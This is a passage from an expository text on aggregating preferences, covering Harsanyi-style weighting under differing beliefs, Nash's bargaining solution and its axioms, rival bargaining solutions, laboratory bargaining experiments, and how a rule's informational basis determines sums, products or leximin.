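w₁P₁(h)E₁(u₁ | h) + w₂P₂(h)E₂(u₂ | h).

Here w₁ and w₂ are the starting weights, P₁(h) is the probability that the first person originally gave to those observations, and E₁(u₁ | h) is the utility that person now expects from the agent's plan. Each person's weight is multiplied by the probability they gave to what happened. If neither Ana nor Ben changes their forecast, Ana's weight is 9 times Ben's after one rainy day and 81 times after two, and a dry day would then bring it back to 9 times. If they had the same beliefs, both weights would always change by the same factor, so the ratio between them would stay constant.

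The shifted weights apply to everything the agent does from then on, including decisions unrelated to rain. After ten rainy days, Ana's weight would be more than three billion times Ben's, although his needs would be no smaller than before. If Ben learned from the weather, he would lose less influence because his later forecasts would be closer to Ana's, but he would not get back what he had already lost.

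The result correctly describes an arrangement both people would accept in advance, but their acceptance is spurious in the same way as the agreement to duel, so the result is a weak argument that better forecasters deserve more. The same agent would arrange the duel if it could, because by the gentlemen's own beliefs fighting is worth 0.5 + 0.5 and not fighting is worth 0.

### Recent changes to the Pareto principle

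Demanding less rationality from the group seems unlikely to avoid the conflict. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) proves a new impossibility theorem in which satisfying the Pareto principle again tends to mean ignoring someone, even when group preferences can take account of people's beliefs quite flexibly.

Other recent work changes the Pareto principle to handle undecided people. Suppose Ana prefers policy A to policy B, and Ben can't decide between them. The usual principle doesn't apply, but neither of them considers B at least as good as A. Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, propose that the group shouldn't consider B at least as good as A either, and call this the Pareto* principle. In their model, an undecided person has several plausible utility functions and considers one lottery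 at least as good as another only if every function ranks it at least as high.

Kurata and Nakamura assume that everyone accepts the same probabilities, and that there is at least one pair of outcomes that everyone definitely ranks the same way. The principle then holds if and only if, whichever plausible utility function we pick for each person, the group has a utility function that is a weighted sum of those picks. So if everyone considers the same utility function plausible, the group can't discard it. An earlier extension of Harsanyi's theorem by Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2015), which used the ordinary Pareto principle, allowed the group to discard it.

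*Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) shows a problem with the new principle when people are unsure about probabilities. Suppose Ana and Ben both think the chance of rain is somewhere between 20 and 80 percent. They compare a safe option worth 0.4 to each of them with a bet that gives Ana 1 and Ben 0 if it rains, and Ana 0 and Ben 1 if it doesn't. Neither will say the bet is at least as good, because it is worth only 0.2 to Ana if the chance of rain is 20 percent, and only 0.2 to Ben if the chance is 80 percent. By the Pareto* principle, the group can't consider the bet at least as good either. Yet with equal weights, the bet has a total of 1 at every probability, compared with 0.8 for the safe option.

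Unanimity can therefore be spurious even between people who have exactly the same beliefs. Ana and Ben are both reluctant to take the bet, but Ana worries that it will stay dry and Ben worries that it will rain. The paper's remedy is to apply the principle only where people have the same tastes. Ana and Ben want opposite weather, so their shared reluctance no longer stops the group from taking the bet.

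## Nash's theorem: maximizing the product of gains

Unlike Harsanyi's theorem, Nash's starts from what people would have if the group never reached a decision, because each person can refuse a deal. In one of Nash's examples, Bill and Jack can trade their belongings but have no money. Bill owns a book, a whip, a ball, a bat and a box, and Jack owns a pen, a toy, a knife and a hat. Nash lists how much utility each of them gets from every item. His rule selects the trade in which Bill gives up everything except the box and gets everything of Jack's except the hat. Bill gains 12 units and Jack gains 5, so the product of their gains is 60.

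If Bill kept the ball, which is worth 2 to him and 1 to Jack, Bill would gain 14 and Jack would gain 4. The sum of their gains would rise from 17 to 18, but the product would fall from 60 to 56. Tripling all of Jack's numbers leaves his preferences the same, but the trade that includes the ball then has the larger sum, 27 against 26. It still has the larger product, 180 against 168. As with the drinks, changing the units can change which option has the largest sum but never which has the largest product.

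### The four axioms

A bargaining problem consists of the set of utility pairs that two people can reach by agreeing and the disagreement point (d₁, d₂), which is what each gets if they don't agree. The set must be convex, meaning it contains every point on the straight line between any two of its points. Lotteries guarantee this. A coin toss between (4, 0) and (0, 4), for example, gives (2, 2). The set must also be bounded and include its boundary, and at least one pair must leave both people better off than disagreement.

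Nash assumed that the two people are highly rational, know each other's preferences and bargain equally well. A bargaining solution is a function that picks one pair from every such problem, and he required it to satisfy four axioms:

- Pareto efficiency: no available outcome is better for one person and at least as good for the other.
- Symmetry: if swapping the two people's utilities changes neither the set nor the disagreement point, both get the same utility.
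- Scale invariance: changing the zero point or unit of one person's utility does not change which outcome the solution picks.
- Contraction independence: removing unchosen options leaves the choice unchanged, as long as the disagreement point stays the same.

Only one solution satisfies all four. Among the outcomes that are at least as good as disagreement for both people, it picks the one that maximizes (u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂).

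### The proof

Suppose Ana's utility x and Ben's utility y can be any nonnegative numbers with y ≤ 100 − x², and both get 0 if they disagree. The product x(100 − x²) is largest when 100 − 3x² = 0, which gives Ana about 5.77 and Ben about 66.7. Any solution satisfying the axioms must pick this point.

First, we divide Ana's utilities by 5.77 and Ben's by 66.7. Scale invariance means this doesn't change which outcome the solution picks. The point with the largest product is now (1, 1), and the frontier is y = 1.5 − 0.5x². The line x + y = 2 touches the frontier at (1, 1) and lies above it everywhere else, because the vertical gap between them is 0.5(x − 1)².

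Next, we enlarge the set to the whole triangle under the line, with corners at (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2). The triangle is symmetric, so both people must get the same utility. The chosen point must also be on the line, by Pareto efficiency, so it must be (1, 1). Finally, we shrink the triangle back to the original set. This removes only unchosen points, so by contraction independence the solution still picks (1, 1), which is 5.77 and 66.7 in the original units.

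The argument works for any convex set, because once the point with the largest product is at (1, 1), nothing in the set can lie above the line. Suppose some point (a, b) did, so that a + b > 2. By convexity, the set would also contain the point a fraction t of the way from (1, 1) to (a, b). The product there is

1 + t(a + b − 2) + t²(a − 1)(b − 1).

For small enough t, the last term is too small to matter and the product is greater than 1, which is a contradiction. Nash drew a square instead of a triangle so that the larger set would also cover outcomes that leave someone worse off than disagreement.

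Checking that the product rule satisfies the axioms is easier. Raising one person's gain without lowering the other's raises the product, changing a unit multiplies every product by the same number, and removing other options doesn't affect the maximum. In a symmetric set, the largest product occurs where the gains are equal. If (a, b) had the largest product with a and b unequal, then (b, a) would have the same product, and the point halfway between them would have a larger one.

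At the chosen point, raising Ana's gain by a small percentage lowers Ben's by the same percentage. For example, raising her gain by 1 percent, or 0.058, lowers his gain of 66.7 by 0.67, which is also 1 percent. The rule needs no common unit of utility because it compares percentages rather than amounts.

### More people and unequal exponents

With n people, the rule maximizes the product of all n gains. The proof is the same, except that the hyperplane u₁ + … + uₙ = n replaces the line. But in this model, either everyone agrees to a deal or there is no deal, so it leaves out deals that two of three people could make without the third.

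Maximizing the product protects people from getting nothing, since the product is zero if anyone gains nothing, however much the others gain. It protects them much less from gaining only a little. In a group of 100, halving one person's gain leaves the product unchanged if the gains of the other 99 each rise by about 0.7 percent.

If we drop the symmetry axiom, the exponents can differ. Nakada and Nakamura (2025), in *The Coarse Nash Bargaining Solutions*, explain why scale invariance still leads to a product. Efficiency, continuity and a version of contraction independence that allows ties together imply that the choices follow a single ranking of utility pairs. Multiplying Ana's utilities by a constant adds a constant to their logarithms, so by scale invariance such additions can't affect the ranking. The ranking must then follow a weighted sum of logarithms, w₁ log u₁ + w₂ log u₂, which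 gives the same order as the product of u₁ raised to the power w₁ and u₂ raised to the power w₂.

On the frontier above, exponents of ⅔ for Ana and ⅓ for Ben give (7.07, 50), and the reverse gives (4.47, 80). Peitler (2024), in *Rational Bargaining*, notes that exponents like these can represent differences in bargaining power, for example in wage negotiations. The axioms don't determine the exponents, just as Harsanyi's axioms don't determine his weights. But Harsanyi's weights have no meaning until we fix the units of utility, while an exponent of ⅔ has the same effect in any units.

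### Rival solutions on the same frontier

The table compares Nash's solution with four others. "Best possible gain" means the most a person could gain without leaving the other worse off than if they had reached no agreement. It is 10 for Ana and 100 for Ben.

| Solution | What it picks | Ana | Ben | Axiom it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | largest product of gains | 5.77 | 66.7 | none |
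| Kalai-Smorodinsky | gains in proportion to best possible gains | 6.18 | 61.8 | contraction independence |
| Equal gains | largest gains that are equal | 9.51 | 9.51 | scale invariance |
| Plain sum | largest total | 0.5 | 99.75 | scale invariance |
| Relative sum | largest total on scales from 0 to 1 | 5 | 75 | contraction independence |

Much of the difference between these solutions comes from the units of utility. If we multiply Ana's utilities by 10, she and Ben can each gain at most 100. The equal-gains solution then gives both of them 61.8, which is the Kalai-Smorodinsky outcome. Maximizing the plain sum gives Ana 50 and Ben 75, which is the relative-sum outcome. The rescaling doesn't change Nash's outcome.

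Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proved that their solution is also the only one that satisfies a set of four axioms. They replaced contraction independence with monotonicity, which requires that Ben not end up with less if the set of outcomes grows but Ana's best possible gain doesn't. Nash's solution violates this. Suppose Ana and Ben get nothing if they disagree, and can reach (100, 0), (0, 100), (75, 75) and any lottery over these and disagreement. Nash's solution is (75, 75). If (100, 70) also becomes available, neither person's best possible gain changes, and whatever Ana gets, Ben could now have at least as much as before. Yet Nash's solution moves to (100, 70), and Ben loses 5. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives both of them about 76.9.

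The equal-gains solution offers a stronger guarantee, because nobody loses when new outcomes become available. But it requires an interpersonal comparison, since someone has to decide when two people's gains are equal. It can also be wasteful. If the best agreement for both people gives Ana 60 and Ben 30, the equal-gains solution limits Ana to 30 without helping Ben.

The plain sum needs the same kind of comparison, but it lets the group's choices obey expected-utility theory. The product doesn't, since it favours the coin toss in Diamond's medicine case. Peitler thinks an arbitrator's choices should be both consistent with expected-utility theory and scale invariant. He therefore proposes that any outcome that is among the best without lotteries must still be among the best when lotteries are added. The standard axioms, combined with this one, a related one about ties, and a weaker form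 of contraction independence, single out the relative sum.

Peitler answers the intuition in favour of a coin toss by asking us to imagine that the toss is secret. Secrecy removes any pleasure people take in a fair procedure, and he assumes the arbitrator has no bias to guard against. He also cites the American Arbitration Association, which says its arbitrators decide clearly in favour of one party in more than 94.5 percent of cases. The figure is weak support, since the parties in most of those cases presumably didn't have equally good claims.

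### The dispute over contraction independence

Nash defended contraction independence by imagining a preliminary agreement. If two people would settle on some outcome when they had many options, they should be willing to promise in advance not to consider some of the others. The promise leaves them with the smaller problem, so its solution should be the same. The lecture notes *Bargaining* argue more simply that removing competing outcomes only makes the chosen one easier to justify.

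Now suppose Ana and Ben are dividing a dollar and would split it equally. A new rule then limits Ana to 60 cents. Under contraction independence they still split the dollar equally, because the rule excludes only divisions they had already rejected. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution instead gives Ana 37.5 cents and Ben 62.5, in proportion to the most each could receive, which is 60 cents for Ana and a dollar for Ben.

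Nydegger and Owen (1974), in *Two-Person Bargaining*, use a restaurant example to show why the axiom is less obvious for two people than for one. It would be odd for a single diner to choose steak over roast beef and then switch to roast beef on hearing that there is also shrimp. But suppose two diners must order the same dish. One ranks steak first, roast beef second and shrimp last, and the other ranks them in reverse. If the only options are steak and roast beef, they might settle on steak. Adding shrimp makes roast beef the natural compromise, even though neither diner ends up ordering shrimp, because it shows that roast beef is in the middle of both rankings.

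The economist William Thomson made a similar objection, which Nakada and Nakamura quote. He asked why the compromise shouldn't move against a person if all the lost options favoured that person. The answer depends on what the solution is for. A judge who already knows how to rank outcomes has no reason to change the ranking when some of them disappear. But in a negotiation, the lost options may have given one side its leverage. Nakamura (2025) makes the same distinction in *Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives and generalized Nash bargaining solutions*, and adds that if a ranking of outcomes already exists, scale invariance becomes the axiom to question.

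Nakamura applies contraction independence only when everyone's best possible gain is equal, both before and after options are removed. His version therefore doesn't apply to the 60-cent limit. Combined with Pareto efficiency, scale invariance, anonymity and continuity, it leaves a family of solutions. Each solution divides each person's gain by their best possible gain, then evaluates outcomes by the product of these ratios, each with an exponent that can vary from outcome to outcome.

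He describes the procedure as a planner consulting experts. Each expert considers a range of exponents, possibly with different credibility, and reports the lowest resulting score for each outcome. The planner uses the highest score that any expert reports. If the only expert considers just equal exponents, the result is Nash's solution. If the only expert considers all exponents equally credible, the lowest score always puts the full weight on whoever has the smallest share of their best possible gain, and the result is the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. On the frontier above, an expert who considers exponents from 0.45 to 0.55 would pick about (6.16, 62.1), which lies between the two solutions. Weakening the axiom in this way therefore still allows Nash's solution, but also allows others.

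Nakada and Nakamura criticize the axiom by considering what happens when options are added. Suppose a planner can't decide between an equal outcome and an unequal one with a higher total, and accepts both. Then a new outcome becomes available that everyone prefers to the equal one, but its total is lower than the unequal one's. The sensible response is to accept the new outcome and the unequal one, and drop the old equal one. The version of contraction independence that allows ties forbids this, because it requires the old equal outcome to remain acceptable if the unequal one does.

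Their weaker axioms allow the planner to remain undecided. For example, a planner who can't choose among exponents from ⅓ to ⅔ for Ana could accept any outcome on the frontier from (4.47, 80) to (7.07, 50).

### Replacing the axiom with a test of fairness

In *Fair Bargains*, Mariotti agrees with the critics that contraction independence isn't a compelling requirement for a fair arbitrator. He replaces it with a principle from Sen and the philosopher Patrick Suppes. Under this principle, if we measure gains on a common scale, an outcome is unfair when another available outcome would be better for both people after we swap their gains. For example, (3, 7) is unfair if (8, 4) is available, because swapping the gains in (8, 4) gives (4, 8).

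An arbitrator who doesn't know the common scale can't apply this test directly. Mariotti therefore requires the chosen outcome to pass on every possible scale, and proves that only Nash's solution does. The Kalai-Smorodinsky outcome, for example, fails if one unit of Ana's utility is worth 10.75 of Ben's. On that scale it is (66.4, 61.8) and Nash's outcome is (62.1, 66.7). Swapping the gains in Nash's outcome gives (66.7, 62.1), which is better for both people than the Kalai-Smorodinsky outcome.

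A similar scale exists for any outcome with a smaller product than Nash's. But no scale can make Nash's outcome fail, because swapping two gains doesn't change their product, and rescaling never changes which outcome has the largest product.

This is a better argument for Nash's solution than the original axiom provides. It works even for a short list of options without lotteries, and it doesn't require comparing one set of options with another. But it assumes that the arbitrator knows nothing about how the two people's utilities compare, and even a little knowledge can allow other solutions to pass the test. Suppose the arbitrator is sure that one unit of Ana's utility is worth no more than five of Ben's. The Kalai-Smorodinsky outcome then passes too, because an outcome that beat it after swapping would have to give Ana a gain of more than 61.8 on Ben's scale, and she can never gain more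 than 50.

### Does the disagreement point reward power?

If Ben can get 50 without Ana's cooperation, Nash's rule maximizes x(50 − x²) instead. Ana's utility falls from 5.77 to 4.08, and Ben's rises from 66.7 to 83.3, although the set of outcomes they can reach together hasn't changed. Ben could also benefit by making disagreement worse for Ana. If disagreement gave her −5 instead of 0, and still gave him 0, she would end up with about 4.34 and he would end up with about 81.1.

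Nash excluded such threats in 1950 by considering only cases in which neither person can affect the other's well-being without consent. But the rule can favour the stronger side even without threats. Suppose Ana and Ben are dividing $100 and get nothing if they disagree. Ana is rich, and her utility is the amount of money she receives. Ben is poor, so the first dollars matter most to him, and his utility is the square root of the amount he receives. The product of their utilities is largest when Ana gets about $67 and Ben gets about $33. The rule gives Ben less because he has more to fear from losing the deal.

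This effect depends on the money being divisible. De Clippel (2009) notes in *Axiomatic Bargaining on Economic Environments with Lotteries* that attitudes to risk make no difference when the only possible outcomes are a fixed prize for one person, a fixed prize for the other, or nothing. If the whole $100 had to go to one person, Ana and Ben would each have a 50% chance of getting it.

One reply is that the theorem was meant as a prediction. Nash wrote that a solution should consist of the gains that two rational bargainers could expect, and a good prediction has to reflect their power. But he also called the outcomes "fair bargains", and anyone who uses the rule to arbitrate needs to explain why its outcomes are fair.

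Another reply is that people won't accept an agreement that leaves them worse off than no agreement. If Ana could get 1 on her own, she would reject the plain sum's offer of 0.5. This is a good reason to treat the disagreement point as a minimum, but it doesn't justify measuring everyone's gains from it. *On the empirical validity of axioms in unstructured bargaining* (Navarro and Veszteg, 2020) describes the deal-me-out solution, which uses the disagreement point only as a minimum. It divides the payoffs equally unless that would leave someone below their disagreement payoff, in which case that person gets their disagreement payoff and the other gets the rest. If two people divide $100 and one of them could get $40 without a deal, the deal-me-out solution gives them $50 each. Nash's solution gives $70 to the one with the alternative, if utility equals money.

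Mariotti acknowledges that Sen described situations in which the disagreement point should have no bearing on justice, but he replies that the point in the formula need not represent disagreement. The theorem requires only a reference point that everyone can improve on, so an arbitrator could start from an equal division of property, for example, instead of from what each side could get by walking away. This avoids rewarding power, but much of the ethical judgment then lies in choosing the reference point. Anyone applying the rule to an AI system would also have to make this choice. Of the solutions in the table, only the plain sum doesn't require a reference point.

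### What people do in the laboratory

Some consequences of scale invariance are easier to see in money than in utility. In one of de Clippel's examples, two people who are neutral about risk can share up to $4, and the natural agreement is $2 each. In another, the first person gains $4 for every dollar the second gives up, so the first could get as much as $16. The two problems look the same when expressed in utility, a simplification whose importance the economist John Roemer was the first to stress. If the first problem ends in $2 each, the second must end in $8 for the first person and $2 for the second.

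Nydegger and Owen tested whether people bargain this way. They seated 30 pairs of male undergraduates face to face, ten pairs in each of three conditions. In the first, each pair could have a dollar if they agreed how to divide it, and all ten split it equally. In the second, one person could receive no more than 60 cents, and all ten pairs still split the dollar equally. Contraction independence requires this result, but the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution does not.

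In the third condition, the pairs divided 60 poker chips, worth 2 cents each to one person and 1 cent each to the other. Under scale invariance, each person should have received 30 chips, worth 60 cents to one and 30 cents to the other. Instead, all ten pairs agreed to split the chips 20 to 40, which gave each person 40 cents.

The experiment treated money as if it were utility. Roth and Malouf (1979) avoided this in *Game-theoretic models and the role of information in bargaining* by having people bargain over lottery tickets. Someone with 40 percent of the tickets had a 40 percent chance of winning a personal prize, and otherwise won nothing. Because each person could get only two results, the percentage of tickets measured expected utility whatever the person's attitude to risk. The participants bargained anonymously through computer terminals. Each played four games, and Nash's solution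 predicts an equal split of the tickets in all of them.

The table gives the first player's average percentage of tickets minus the second's. Players knew both prizes in the full-information condition (11 pairs) and only their own in the partial-information condition (8 pairs).

| Prizes | Limit on second player's tickets | Full information | Partial information |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 and $1 | none | 0.0 | 0.0 |
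| $1 and $1 | 60% | 1.9 | −1.3 |
| $1.25 and $3.75 | none | 34.6 | −2.5 |
| $1.25 and $3.75 | 60% | 21.6 | 2.5 |

When the prizes were equal, the limit made little difference, although the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution predicts a gap of 25 points. When the prizes were unequal and both players had full information, the player with the smaller prize got many more tickets. A gap of 50 points would have given both players the same expected winnings, and the average gap in the third game was more than half that. When players didn't know each other's prizes, they divided the tickets almost equally, as scale invariance predicts.

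But the players may have divided the tickets equally only because tickets were all they could compare. Roth and Malouf (1982), in *Scale Changes and Shared Information in Bargaining*, tested this with chips. In some games, the two players could share up to 100 chips. In others, one player could have up to 150 chips, but had to give up two for every chip the other received. Scale invariance predicts that in the second kind of game, the player with the higher maximum would get 37.5 more chips than the other. When players knew only the value of their own chips, the average differences were between 2 and 7 chips, because players who couldn't compare their money compared chips instead.

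Most pairs of players accepted unequal chances when equal ones would have hurt one player without helping the other. In one game, one player could have at most a 60 percent chance of a prize and the other at most 30 percent, and lowering either player's chance didn't raise the other's. Pairs agreed on 60 and 30 in 17 of 19 trials, and only one pair chose 30 each.

These results are strong evidence against scale invariance as a description of how people bargain, but weaker evidence against it as a principle. People who care about ending up equal have preferences that depend on both payoffs, so neither money nor lottery tickets fully measure their utility. An arbitrator may also have good reasons to ignore comparisons that bargainers make. Still, the experiments show that people readily compare their gains with others' and consider the comparison relevant to fairness.

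Navarro and Veszteg ran a larger test with 210 participants, nearly all of them students, in Paris and Tokyo. Pairs had five minutes to divide 150 virtual hens, whose eggs they sold for real money. The 12 versions of the game differed in how many eggs each person's hens laid, how much tax each person paid, and how many hens each would get without an agreement. The data again supported contraction independence and went against scale invariance. They also supported monotonicity, which Nash's solution violates. The most common agreement divided the money equally.

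Some people even accepted equal payoffs that were worse for them than disagreement. In one version, the first person's hens laid two eggs each and the second person's laid one. Without an agreement, they would get 90 and 30 hens, for payoffs of 180 and 30. Equal division gave them 100 each, while Nash's solution would have given them 210 and 45. More than half of the agreements in this version left someone with less than their disagreement payoff. Equal division became rare only when it would have left someone at least 62 percent below that payoff.

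## How the information a rule may use decides which rule is unique

Majority rule, the sum of utilities and the product of gains can each pick a different option for the same group. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cal must choose among three options, and each gets a utility of 0 if they fail to agree.

| Option | Ana | Ben | Cal | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 2 | 12 | 50 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 18 | 20 | 18 |
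| C | 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 128 |

Ana and Ben both prefer A to the other two options, so A beats each of them 2 to 1 in a head-to-head vote. B has the largest sum and C the largest product, even if the group can also choose lotteries. Changing the numbers shows which facts each rule depends on.

| Change | Majority rule | Equal-weight sum | Product of gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | A | B | C |
| Divide Cal's utilities by 4 | A | A | C |
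| Add 20 to Cal's utility for every option, but not for disagreement | A | B | A |
| Replace Cal's 2, 18 and 8 with 7, 9 and 8 | A | A | A |
| Move the disagreement point to (3.5, 3.5, 0) | A | B | A or C, by lottery |

Dividing Cal's utilities by 4 changes the sums to 10.5, 6.5 and 10, so A now has the largest. Every product shrinks to a quarter of its size, so C still has the largest. Adding 20 to Cal's utilities instead raises all three sums by the same amount, so their order stays the same, but the products become 550, 38 and 448, so A now has the largest product. Cal's utilities for A and C rise from 2 and 8 to 22 and 28, which are much closer in percentage terms, so his preference for C over A affects the product less.

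The new numbers 7, 9 and 8 keep Cal's ranking but change his choices among lotteries. He used to find C as good as a lottery with a three-in-eight chance of B and a five-in-eight chance of A. Now he finds it as good as an even chance of A or B. This change doesn't affect a head-to-head vote, but it does affect the sum and the product.

In the last row, Ana and Ben can each get 3.5 without a deal, so they would refuse B. If the group chooses A with probability p and C otherwise, Ana and Ben each gain 0.5 + p on average, and Cal gains 8 − 6p. The product (0.5 + p)²(8 − 6p) is largest at p = 13/18, so the group chooses C with probability 5/18. Without lotteries, the product rule would choose A, because the product is 4.5 for A and 2 for C.

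### What each rule has to ignore

d'Aspremont and Gevers (2002), in *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability*, describe the information available to a rule by listing the changes to people's utility numbers that must not affect the group's ranking. The more changes the rule has to ignore, the less information it can use.

| Changes the rule must ignore | What it can still compare | Example |
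|---|---|---|
| Any order-preserving change, different for each person | two options for one person | majority rule |
| A new zero and a new unit for each person | the sizes of one person's own gains | Nash's product, with a disagreement point |
| A new zero for each person and one new unit for everyone | one person's gain with another's | the sum |
| Any order-preserving change, the same for everyone | one person's level with another's | priority to the worst off |
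| One new zero and one new unit for everyone | both gains and levels across people | all weighted sums and priority to the worst off |

In Harsanyi's theorem, the weights express the comparison between people, and the theorem does not determine their values. If Ana and Ben each have a weight of 1, the weighted sum is highest for A when Cal's weight is below ⅓, for C when it is between ⅓ and ⅗, and for B when it is above ⅗.

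Dividing Cal's utilities by 4 may only relabel his scale, in which case it shouldn't affect the outcome. But it may also record a discovery that his gains are a quarter as important as we thought. Nash's framework treats the two cases alike, because it has no common scale on which to state the discovery. So scale invariance is much harder to accept if we can compare people's gains than if we can't.

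### When a rule has too little information

If a group's ranking can't depend on the zero or unit of each person's utility scale, treating people equally can force it to rank all outcomes as equally good. Suppose the group ranks pairs of utilities for Ana and Ben, and considers (1, 0) and (0, 1) equally good because swapping the two people shouldn't matter. By changing each person's zero and unit, we can turn these into any two pairs where Ana prefers the first and Ben prefers the second, so the group must be indifferent whenever Ana and Ben disagree. Then (3, 3) is as good as (4, 1), which is as good as (2, 2). So (3, 3) is only as good as (2, 2), although both people prefer (3, 3). d'Aspremont and Gevers prove that under these conditions, every outcome is as good as every other for any number of people.

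Giving up anonymity leads to a dictator. Suppose a rule produces a transitive ranking for every profile, satisfies the weak Pareto principle, and ranks two options using only people's utilities for those two. If it must also ignore the zero and unit of each person's utility scale, the group always follows one person's strict preferences. The proof shows that an option with a larger weighted sum of utilities must win, but changing one person's unit can reverse the order of two weighted sums unless only one person has a positive weight. Arrow's problem therefore remains even if we know everyone's preferences over lotteries, as long as we can't compare one person's gains with another's.

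The rules in earlier sections avoid this result in different ways. With three or more options, majority rule can produce intransitive rankings. The Borda count and relative utilitarianism let other options affect how the group ranks a pair. Nash's rule measures every outcome from the disagreement point. Social choice rules have no disagreement point, and Vartiainen (2007) cites a result by Conley and colleagues that none of them satisfies the standard bargaining axioms. Vartiainen's solution chooses a reference point and an outcome together, taking the combination with the largest Nash product.

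Rankings can also hide unfairness. In an example from d'Aspremont and Gevers, three selfish people have equal claims to a cake, but every available division gives the same person less than a third and splits the rest equally between the other two. If the divisions are 30-35-35, 20-40-40 and 10-45-45, majority rule and the Borda count both choose the last one, which is the worst for the person with the smallest share.

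They don't conclude that voting is a bad way to make political decisions. A voting procedure has to work with people's preferences as they are and with voters who misreport them, whereas someone judging whether an outcome is fair can make comparisons that ballots don't record. So a person can consistently approve of a voting procedure and object to a law it produces.

### Comparing gains, levels or both

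If a rule can compare gains but not levels, the equal-weight sum is the only rule that satisfies the weak Pareto principle and anonymity. Anonymity here means that rearranging the utilities within an outcome makes it neither better nor worse. The proof, which goes back to the mathematician John Milnor, doesn't use lotteries or expected-utility theory.

The outcomes (4, 4, 8) and (1, 1, 14) have the same total. Because levels don't matter, we can subtract the same number from a person's utility in both outcomes. Subtracting 1 from Ana's, 1 from Ben's and 8 from Cal's leaves (3, 3, 0) and (0, 0, 6). By anonymity, we can put each list in increasing order, which gives (0, 3, 3) and (0, 0, 6). Subtracting 3 from the last person's utility in both leaves (0, 3, 0) and (0, 0, 3). These are the same list in a different order, so the original outcomes must be equally good.

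If one outcome has a larger total, we can lower everyone's utility in it by the same amount until the totals match. The lowered version is as good as the other outcome, and everyone prefers the original to the lowered version, so the outcome with the larger total is better.

The proof replaces each case with an equivalent one until the answer is obvious, much as May's proof exchanges voters and options and Nash's changes the scales. Kaminski (2004), in *Social choice and information*, studies this pattern in general and proves that, for a class of axioms he calls algebraic, a rule has a characterization if and only if a suitable path of such steps exists.

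More rules become possible when they can compare both gains and levels. One is leximin, which picks the option where the worst-off person has the most utility and breaks ties by comparing the next worst off, and so on. In the example, the lowest utilities are 2, 1 and 4, so leximin picks C. Its mirror image, leximax, gives priority to the best off and picks B.

A theorem by Deschamps and Gevers, which d'Aspremont and Gevers present in a slightly modified form, characterizes these rules together with the sum. It applies to three or more people and assumes the strong Pareto principle and two further axioms. Separability requires that people who are indifferent among all the options not affect how the group ranks them. Minimal individual symmetry requires that for any two people there be at least one conflict, affecting nobody else, in which the group is indifferent. If the group's ranking can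 depend on comparisons of both gains and levels, only three kinds of rule remain:

- leximin
- leximax
- rules that prefer whichever outcome has the larger weighted sum, with a positive weight for everyone

Which of these rules remain then depends on what the group may compare. If it can't compare levels, only the weighted sums remain. For example, adding 3 to Cal's utilities raises the lowest utilities to 5, 1 and 4, so leximin switches to A, while B still has the largest sum. If the group can compare levels but not gains, the weighted sums are ruled out. Replacing everyone's utilities with their square roots changes the sums to about 5.9, 6.2 and 6.8, so C replaces B as the option with the largest sum, while leximin still picks C. Assuming that the group sometimes accepts a smaller gap between a better-off and a worse-off person, with nobody else affected, is enough to exclude leximax.

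The choice between sums and products can also depend on a single axiom. Suppose all utilities are positive, and the group's ranking of outcomes is continuous and satisfies the strong Pareto principle. If adding a constant to any one person's utilities must not change the ranking, the group ranks outcomes by a weighted sum of utilities. If multiplying any one person's utilities by a positive constant must not change the ranking, the group ranks outcomes by the product of utilities, each raised to a fixed exponent for that person, as in Nash's theorem without symmetry. Anonymity makes the weights or exponents equal.

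d'Aspremont and Gevers write that our intuitions about justice give little direct help in judging restrictions on the information a rule may use, so they judge the restrictions by the rankings they imply. This is reasonable, but it weakens the theorems as arguments for the rules. Someone who accepts a restriction because it leads to the sum can't cite that restriction as independent support for the sum.

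### When only utilities count

Suppose Cal gets 18 units of utility from option B, either because it pays for medical treatment or because it pays for a boat. All three rules treat these cases the same because they rest on welfarism, the assumption that only people's utility levels matter to the group choice.

Welfarism can follow from axioms that don't mention it. d'Aspremont and Gevers assume that there are at least three options and that a rule ranks them for every possible profile of utility numbers. They also assume Pareto indifference and a form of independence, under which the ranking of two options depends only on people's utilities for those two. This condition is weaker than Arrow's independence, because utility numbers can contain more information than rankings. Together, these assumptions imply welfarism, meaning that one ranking of utility lists applies to every choice the group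 makes.

Suppose the group prefers a swimming pool with utilities (4, 4, 8) to a library with utilities (5, 5, 2). Now take a profile in which these utilities stay the same and a road also gives (4, 4, 8). By Pareto indifference, the road is as good as the pool, so the group prefers the road to the library. By independence, it has this preference in every profile where the road and the library have these utilities. We can replace the library with a theatre in the same way. Facts about the options can therefore affect the group's preference only by changing someone's utility.

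Nash's theorem builds welfarism into the definition of a bargaining problem, which contains only the available utility pairs and the disagreement point. Chen and Maskin (1999), in *Bargaining, Production, and Monotonicity in Economic Environments*, show that this restriction excludes perhaps the most common way to divide a single good, splitting it equally. Suppose Ana and Ben are dividing a cake, and each has a utility of 0 for none of it and 1 for all of it. Ana's utility reaches ½ when she has a quarter of the cake, but Ben's reaches ½ only when he has three-quarters. Each utility rises at a steady rate between these points.

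An equal split of the cake gives Ana a utility of ⅔ and Ben a utility of ⅓. The utility pairs they can reach are all those with a total of at most 1, which is a symmetric set, so Nash's symmetry axiom requires equal utilities. Efficiency then requires that each get ½, so Ana gets a quarter of the cake and Ben gets the rest. The symmetry axiom applies here to two people with quite different preferences, though it sounds like a requirement to treat similar people alike.

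### Nash's axioms for concrete alternatives

Roemer (1990), in *Welfarism and Axiomatic Bargaining Theory*, restated Nash's axioms in terms of alternatives instead of utility pairs. In his version, a problem consists of two people's expected-utility functions, a set of lotteries over a fixed finite list of alternatives, and the lottery that results if they disagree. A mechanism picks one available lottery in every problem and must satisfy the natural versions of Pareto efficiency, symmetry, contraction independence and scale invariance.

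Roemer proved that these axioms barely restrict the mechanism. Suppose we choose any Pareto-efficient lottery in each of a finite number of problems, and our choices don't directly contradict any of the axioms. Then some continuous mechanism makes exactly those choices and satisfies all the axioms in every problem.

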